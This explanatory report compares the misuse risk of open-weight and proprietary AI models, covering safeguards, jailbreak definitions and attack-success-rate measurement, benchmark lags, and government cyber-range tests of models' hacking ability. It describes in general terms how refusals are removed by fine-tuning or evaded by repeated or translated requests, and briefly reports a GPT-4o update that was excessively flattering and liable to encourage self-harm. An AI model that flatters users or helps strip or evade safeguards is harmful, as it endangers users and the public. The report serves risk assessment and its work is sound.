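# How dangerous capability differs between AI models, and how far proprietary frontier models can be jailbroken

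## Open weights, refusals and jailbreaks: what is being compared

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models, as do AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. How a model responds depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are a very large set of numbers learned from enormous quantities of examples during training. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

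A proprietary, or closed, model's weights stay with its developer, while an open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given date. The skills that make them useful to a virologist or a security engineer can also help someone who is planning an attack, so developers add safeguards, meaning all their measures against misuse. People often treat open-weight models as one class of danger, because users can strip out the safeguards, and proprietary models as safe, because they refuse harmful requests.

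### How a user reaches a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes seven levels of access to models, ordered from closed to open. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three levels offer access through an app, through a programming interface (API) that lets a customer's own software send requests, and through an API that also permits fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model. At all four of these levels, the weights stay on machines the provider controls. The last three levels let users download the weights, and differ in what else the developer publishes and under what licence.

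*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to run a downloaded open-weight model: on the user's own computers, on rented cloud machines, or through a hosting company that runs it for customers. The developer sees none of this use by default, but a hosting company knows which models it is serving and could help with monitoring. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) said in 2024 that large models are more likely than small ones to depend on commercial data centres, so many people who download a frontier open-weight model could not run it at home.

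### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Refusal training changes a model's weights to teach it to decline harmful requests, so every downloaded copy includes that change. With data filtering, which also shapes the weights, the developer removes dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A model with refusal training alone may know the answer and withhold it.

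Other safeguards run on the provider's machines. A safety classifier is a separate system that screens requests, reasoning or answers and can block them. Staff and software also monitor accounts for misuse and ban offenders. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes its classifiers as one layer alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact. It deliberately sets them to block some harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. These safeguards depend on the provider controlling access to the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer can publish a classifier with its open weights, but users can choose not to run it.

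| Safeguard | Proprietary model | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The missing knowledge stays missing | The same, unless the user supplies the missing material |
| Refusal training | Users can try to get around it | Users can also remove it from the weights |
| Safety classifier | The provider runs and updates it | The user decides whether to run it |
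| Monitoring and bans | The provider can detect misuse and close accounts | The developer sees nothing and has no account to close |
| Correction or withdrawal | Reaches every user at once | Leaves existing copies working |

Two OpenAI releases illustrate the last row. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI updated its proprietary model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

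The division is less sharp in practice than in the table. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning can also override a proprietary model's refusals where the provider lets customers fine-tune it through an API. The developer of an open-weight model may also offer it through an app with classifiers switched on, but those classifiers don't affect copies running elsewhere.

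### Jailbreaks, and how testers score them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Suppose a bakery trains the chatbot on its website to keep the house recipes secret. If the chatbot refuses one customer who asks for the rye loaf recipe but gives it to another who words the request in an unusual way, the unusual wording is a jailbreak.

A jailbreak is universal if the same trick works on nearly all the requests a model is meant to refuse. Testers define this slightly differently. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Xander Davies of AISI stresses reliability. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he describes an attack that consistently yields accurate harmful information across the many exchanges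 a harmful process requires. There is also disagreement about what counts as a jailbreak at all. Under the broader definition used above, one answer that the model is meant to refuse is enough. Anthropic used a narrower definition when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted answers on sensitive topics from its model Claude Fable 5. The company told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true one would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities.

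The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak obtains a compliant answer, as a stated judge scores it. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. If the judge finds that the trick extracted 30 of the 40 recipes, the rate is 75%. With *n* requests and up to *K* attempts at each,

attack success rate = (number of requests with at least one success in *K* attempts) / *n*.

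The formula counts requests, not answers, so repeating an attack raises the rate even if the attack itself doesn't improve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *p* = 1%, where 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one success.

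The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages that are scarce in training data, using 50 requests on each of three small open-weight models. A judge that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success recorded 144 successes in 150 attempts, or 96.0%. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were recorded 4, or 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review only translated the request back into English, which the first judge would count as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

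Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. They add that the judge only approximates the standard the tester cares about, often poorly.

### Uplift and marginal risk

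Neither kind of jailbreak score measures whether the answers help the person who gets them. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. If three in ten amateur bakers can reproduce the rye loaf unaided and six in ten can do it with the chatbot's help, the uplift is 30 percentage points. If the chatbot had given out forty recipes with the wrong quantities of flour, its attack success rate might have been 100% and its uplift zero.

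Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. If the bakery's recipes are in a cookbook in every library, publishing the chatbot's weights reveals very little, however helpful the chatbot is. Kapoor and colleagues built their 2024 assessment of open models around this comparison, and NTIA turned it into three conditions. A risk counts as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from less capable AI or from non-AI technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation.

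The baseline for judging a jailbreak changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same output from the same model would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

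Marginal risk is a useful measure, but it falls as unsafe systems become more common. NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the related problem that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together cause a large increase in total risk.

### The assumption about open-weight models

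With these terms in hand, the case for treating open-weight models as one class of danger looks like this:

1. Nobody can recall the weights of an open-weight model after release.
2. People who have the weights can remove the refusals.
3. Therefore, all open-weight models are equally dangerous.

Both premises are close to true. Hosting sites can take a model down, which will stop some casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and in their view developers can at most make this laborious.

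The conclusion still doesn't follow without a further claim, that all open-weight models are equally capable of helping with harm once their refusals are gone. Suppose one open-weight model fits on a phone and translates menus, and another can find unknown flaws in banking software. Neither can be recalled, and both can lose their refusals, but removing the menu translator's refusals doesn't give it the ability to find those flaws.

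That claim is hard to defend once it is made explicit. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) looked at the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators on the main hosting site and found that some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect proxy for capability, as they acknowledge, but a difference that large makes equal capability very unlikely. Even the strongest open-weight models trail the proprietary frontier by some months.

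The two premises count against the conclusion. If refusals offer no lasting protection, they cannot make one open-weight model safer than another, so differences in underlying capability matter more. Tse and colleagues reason this way in recommending that an open-weight model be judged by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, with lighter measures for models well below the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise warns only that "some models" might enable acute misuse if their developers released the weights.

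### The assumption about proprietary models

The matching argument on the other side is:

1. Proprietary models refuse harmful requests.
2. Users can reach a proprietary model only through its provider.
3. Therefore, the model's dangerous capabilities are out of a misuser's reach.

A single refusal doesn't show that a model's safeguards will hold whatever a misuser types. It is a response to one input on one occasion, and the model may still have the knowledge it declined to give. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B, a small, old open-weight model. It refused all 50 of their harmful requests when asked each one once. When they put each request to it 100 times in the original wording, with no jailbreak, the stricter of their judges found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The model ran without classifiers or account bans, so the result cannot be carried over to a well-defended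 proprietary system.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (June 2026) concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that probably no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance. The company says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the successful ones through monitoring. On this account, safeguards make misuse harder, but how much harder varies. A provider that discovers a jailbreak can also block it and close the user's account, which the developer of an open-weight model can no longer do once the weights are released.

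The argument also assumes that nobody steals the weights. A thief could remove the refusals, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

### Four questions about any model

Given the missing premises, whether a model is open or closed seems a poor proxy for how dangerous it is. The danger from either kind depends on the answers to four questions.

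1. What can the model do? This means its skill at harmful tasks with no safeguards in the way, since a polite refusal can hide either ignorance or expertise.
2. How much of that skill survives when someone removes or evades the safeguards? Fine-tuning might damage a model's abilities, and a jailbreak might produce vaguer or less accurate answers than a plain request would. If the developer filtered the training data well, there may be little to recover.
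3. What does removal cost? The bill includes money, computing power, expertise, time and the chance of getting caught. Tse and colleagues distinguish four sorts of actor, from ordinary users with ready-made tools up to groups with resources like a developer's own. They point out that the groups interact: one professional team can strip an open-weight model and republish it, after which ordinary users need only download the result. A jailbreak of a proprietary model can spread too, but the provider may block it.
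4. What could the attacker do anyway? The comparison has to include search engines, textbooks, specialist software, open-weight models already in circulation, and any proprietary model with weaker safeguards.

A model adds little danger if its capability is low enough or if the attacker's alternatives are good enough, whatever the answers to the other questions. Cases between these are harder, and the answers can't be multiplied into a score. An open-weight model some months behind the frontier, with refusals that are very easy to remove, may be more or less dangerous than a stronger proprietary model that is hard to jailbreak. It depends on whether the attacker's task needs the stronger model's extra capability.

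## How far open-weight models trail on general benchmarks

What a model can do is the easiest of the four questions to measure. Developers and outside testers test every notable model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. General benchmarks cover subjects such as programming, science, mathematics and office work. They don't test skill at causing harm, but they roughly show how much ability a person gives up by downloading a model instead of paying for the best one.

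### How to compute a lag

Testers usually express the difference as a lag in time. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on date *D*, and the model scores *S* on some benchmark. Let *T* be the earliest date on which the public could use a proprietary model that scored at least *S*. Then

lag = *D* − *T*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this calculation for major releases from May 2024 to December 2026, using scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. Besides this lag at release, Raschka gives a lag of 93 days as of 3 December, the day he was writing.

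The extra 29 days are the time from 4 November to 3 December, during which neither model changed. The 64-day figure is how late Kimi arrived, so it will stay the same. The 93-day figure is how long ago the best open-weight model's level was first reached, so it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights. The 64-day figure is the one to use for how long a new ability stays behind a provider's safeguards, while the 93-day figure is better for comparing what people can download today with what they can rent.

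The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on 1 December. Among other well-known releases in Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days, Kimi K3 by 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days.

*How far behind are open models*, a study of 17 benchmarks, separates the backward-looking question of how far back one must go to find a proprietary model as good as today's best open-weight model from the forward-looking question of how long open-weight models will take to match today's best proprietary model. Every lag in this section is of the first kind. People usually care more about the second, but nobody can measure it yet, because no open-weight model had matched the best proprietary model as of 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

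### What goes into a score

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail are only as reliable as the benchmark scores behind them, and those scores go out of date quickly. Once the best models solve nearly everything in a benchmark, testers replace it with something harder. Artificial Analysis has done this with its better-known Intelligence Index, which draws on nine tests. Only four of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 have counterparts in version 5.0.1, and all four were revised. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Kimi K2.6 was one of two joint leaders among open-weight models in April, with 54 points. Its much stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now leads with 46 points, a lower score because the tests are harder.

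The Progress Index gets around this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple version and explains it by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

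*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Testers estimate *θ* and *δ* by finding the values that best fit a large table of successes and failures. Fitting all the models and tasks together lets them compare an old model with a new one even if the two took mostly different tests, as long as other models took some tests from each set.

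The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It combines results from many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, or around 7 points. Its May 2026 update, which covers the period since January, put the average at four months and 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The gap on any one day can be quite different, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at five points on 1 September. Proprietary models have since improved. *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 166 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in October (Mantell and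 Stewart, 2026) and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), an increase as large as the average gap in the May update.

Differences of a few points deserve some caution. Epoch re-estimates all the scores as new results come in. In 2025 it used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 as an example of a gap of around 7 points. In the 2026 scores, o3 has risen to 147.3 while GPT-5 is still fixed at 150, so the gap is now under three points. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap.

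### The spread among open-weight models

All of these lags are for the best open-weight model at the time. For example, the online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) follows 324 open-weight models, but its lag chart includes only the 23 that beat every earlier open-weight model. The other 301 were further behind when they came out, and many were much further behind.

Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of its page comparing open-weight models, shows how far apart current releases are, and the table gives a selection. The last column is a rough estimate of the memory needed to hold the weights at four bits per parameter, a common level of compression.

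| Open-weight model | Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | Parameters (billions) | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 2,800 | 1,400 GB |
| Tencent Hy4 | 35 | 774 | 390 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 753 | 380 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 1,100 | 550 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | 27 | 14 GB |
| Beam 1.0 | 18 | 501 | 250 GB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 120 | 60 GB |

Kimi is 11 points ahead of the runner-up, Tencent Hy4, which is 15 points ahead of Qwen3.8 27B. So "about three months behind" is true of only one open-weight model in December 2026, and that model needs a rack of specialised hardware. Qwen3.8 27B would fit on a well-equipped laptop, but it scores less than half as much as Kimi. Mozilla found the same pattern in September on the older version of the index, where the best model that runs on a single server was 10 points below the top score and the best that runs on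 a single graphics processor was 23 below.

Parameter count is a poor guide to the ability of open-weight models. Qwen3.8 27B beats Beam 1.0, which has more than 18 times as many parameters.

Older small models are weaker still. In Epoch's October 2025 scores, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two 2024 models that run on an ordinary laptop, scored 118 and 119, about level with a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family behind the original ChatGPT. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, also open-weight, scored 140, and GPT-5 scored 150. The small models were about twice as far from DeepSeek-R1 as DeepSeek-R1 was from GPT-5. If general ability is even a loose guide to what a model could contribute to an attack, knowing that a model is open-weight is very little help in judging its danger, because the category includes both Llama 3.1 8B and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

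### One model, two months behind or eight

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. On the Intelligence Index it was 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag in the tracker's history. DeepSeek's own results put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which also implied a lag of about two months. But CAISI tested it and found it about eight months behind, on a par with GPT-5.

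CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of them used tasks that are not public. On CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On the restricted part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46%, against 63% for Opus and 79% for GPT-5.5. It was never more than three points behind GPT-5.5 in three school mathematics contests, but this is weak evidence of equal ability, because every score was above 90%, which left the stronger model little room to score higher.

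GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, showed a similar but milder pattern. The tracker puts it 3.4 months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older. GLM-5.2 came close to the leading proprietary models on mathematics and science, and it scored 91.4% on a public test of graduate-level science questions, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. But it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

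The 17-benchmark study suggests these two cases are typical. It made about 110 comparisons, each measuring the time between a proprietary model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

The most likely explanation is that some developers train on material that resembles the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Another possible explanation is that testers who want to keep private questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Hosting problems are probably not the whole explanation, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud machines under its own control, first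 checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores, and still found a lag of eight months.

Leaks can also favour proprietary models. According to the study's appendix, OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and testing proprietary models on ARC-AGI means sending the questions to their developers' machines. If that raised the proprietary scores, the private-test lag of eight to ten months is somewhat too long. The two-month figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to defend because they rely on public tests, which developers can prepare for.

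The lag also depends on the subject. For cybersecurity alone, Barry estimates that open-weight models trail by 6-7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

### Is the lag shrinking?

Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, showed in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) how easily extrapolating from one index can give a dramatic answer. Open-weight models' lag on the Intelligence Index had been falling since the summer of 2024, and a straight line drawn through it reached zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from the index's publisher, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Most of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other tests, it had grown moderately.

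Dborin meant the date as a warning about single benchmarks, and it has now passed. On 3 December, Raschka's count was 93 days, but it used a different index from the one Dborin extrapolated.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and rejects the idea of one continuous trend. The eras are simple question-answering and short programs up to 2024, then reasoning, then agents that carry out long tasks. According to the paper, a proprietary developer opens each era by jumping ahead with a new kind of model. The gap closes as competitors work out how to build one, then reopens with the next jump.

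They also find that the time open-weight models take to match an era's first proprietary model halves with each era. In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The halving is less regular than they suggest, since 4.8 months is close to half of 8.5 but six months is about 70% of it. The finding also covers only the first model of each era, which its developer had usually surpassed by the time an open-weight model matched it.

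Other sources show different trends. The tracker's lag peaked near ten months in December 2024 and has shrunk since. In the 17-benchmark study, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The evidence doesn't establish a trend because the results depend so much on the tests used. Most of it is consistent with a lag of a few months on public benchmarks and a longer lag on unfamiliar tasks.

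### Distillation and unreleased models

The lag may be so short partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently, and Cloutier and colleagues list it as one way proprietary developers' advances spread. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. The article suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is weaker in some areas than one would expect from its general scores.

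If that is right, the general indexes may understate how far open-weight models trail on other tasks. A distilled model learns most about the kinds of task its developer collected answers for, and those are likely to overlap with what benchmarks test, so it may match its teacher there and fall short elsewhere. The lag would also depend partly on how well proprietary developers prevent copying, and could lengthen if they got better at it.

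On the other hand, these figures may understate the lag, because they all count from the day a proprietary model became available to the public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training the model behind Claude Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, 114 days before its release. If so, Amazon Ergo's lag would be 289 days measured from the end of Anthropic's training, compared with 175 days measured from the public release. Amazon presumably took some time to release Ergo too, so the lag between the two companies' internal work would be shorter than 289 days.

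The release date is the right starting point for assessing misuse by the public, because only the developer and any partners it chose could use the model before then. The date training finished is better for judging how far ahead the leading developers are and how much warning they have of what will later be downloadable.

### Why a constant lag can hide a growing difference

A lag in months doesn't measure how much ability separates two models. In Raschka's figures, Amazon Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro and 14 points below it. Kimi's own lag of 93 days was only slightly longer than that 84-day difference, but Kimi was 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

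On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time, and about 60% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time. These figures are averages over many subjects, and CAISI's results show that the gap is much smaller in some subjects and larger in others.

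Mozilla's estimate shows how the speed of progress enters. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla put the open-weight lag at about 4.4 months and found that the horizon of proprietary models doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag *L* and a doubling time *d*, the proprietary horizon is longer by a factor of

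2^(*L*/*d*) = 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74.

With a lag of 4.4 months, the best open-weight model has a horizon of about seven hours when the best proprietary model has one of 12 hours. After both horizons double, they are about 14 hours and 24 hours, so the difference has grown from about five hours to ten although the lag is the same. If proprietary progress sped up so that the horizon doubled every three months, the same lag would make the best proprietary model's horizon about 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight model's.

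In Mozilla's fit, open-weight models improve faster, with their horizon doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the two horizons would meet in about eleven months. That forecast needs caution for the same reason as Dborin's line, and Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. There may also be little data on open-weight models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* noted that the last Chinese model METR had measured at the time was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025.

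If no open-weight model can do an attacker's task, a defender can use the gap between open-weight and proprietary models to estimate roughly how long it will be before one can. Once an open-weight model is good enough for the task, a downloaded copy stays just as useful for it even as proprietary models improve.

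## Tests of dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology

CAISI reports scores for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and software engineering, and the two were never more than 2.1 percentage points apart. But GLM-5.2 was better at hacking. It scored 39% on CAISI's collection of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with an estimated 32% for DeepSeek. The difference was clearer when AISI had them attack a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading proprietary model from November 2025, while DeepSeek did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was never among the best at hacking.

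### Why a general score is not enough

General scores do carry some information about danger. A model that can't program can't write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. But an attack may also depend on getting through a long chain of steps without a fatal mistake, and most general benchmarks consist of short tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model completes each one with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is

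*p*^32.

The success rate of a long attack is 52% if *p* is 98%, 19% if *p* is 95%, and 3% if *p* is 90%. So a three-point difference that would look negligible on a test of single questions can nearly triple the success rate of a long attack. The formula is only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others.

Developers can also improve one skill more than others. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, having it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scores 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, and nobody could infer its hacking ability from that gap. Developers can also limit a skill, as Moonshot tried to do by filtering cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

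Even within cybersecurity, a model's score on one skill may not reflect its ability in others. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a weakness and building an exploit for it, and an attacker needs to do both. In CAISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview outscored GPT-5.5 at building exploits, 57.2% to 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on the hacking puzzles, 70.5% to 65.6%.

### AISI's study of July 2026

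AISI had tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, but this was its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail. AISI tested models on short tasks and long simulated attacks.

The 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, taking programs apart to see how they work, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone technical with little security knowledge, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight call for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

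At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The long attacks take place on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which experts have planted flaws. The range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

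GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Its average was level with that of Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it. The overall estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2, which was 4 months behind on the short tasks and 7 on the ranges. DeepSeek lagged by five months on the short tasks and by more than seven on the range.

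The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28. AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so it may have paid different amounts.

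An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help if DeepSeek sometimes succeeds by luck, but they don't help if every run stalls at the same step.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep following a long plan. It made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. But the networks had no human defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company's.

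In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. The July results show open-weight models catching up with the level of hacking ability reached before those jumps. AISI said these results cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the leading proprietary models. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable proprietary models had done so in six and seven.

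The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. There are 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, and the score is the percentage of available milestones the model reaches.

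Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 reached the top milestone on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on 20 on average. Its 32% therefore reflects partial progress, which for many purposes does not amount to an attack. Small differences in the score also mean little, since CAISI's own report had listed GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark.

Kimi K3 was clearly well behind the proprietary frontier at building exploits, even though it trailed by only 95 days in Raschka's general comparison. However, the cybersecurity assessment was preliminary, and it based its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

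The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. One of them, "Doing Life", has real-time antivirus software on every machine. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on that range in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that a successful Kimi run cost about $42. Neither model finished the hardest range, "Zero Energy".

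Ten tries are too few to rank the two models. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and with two, anywhere from 3% to 56%. It is fair to call the models "comparable", but the data would also fit a sizeable difference in either direction.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, which implies a lag of about five months. The lag would be longer if an earlier proprietary model, such as Mythos Preview, could have done equally well on the new ranges. UK AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July, while open-weight models have become more skilled. An open-weight model has now reached the level of a proprietary model released after the April jumps, which partly resolves the doubt AISI raised in July.

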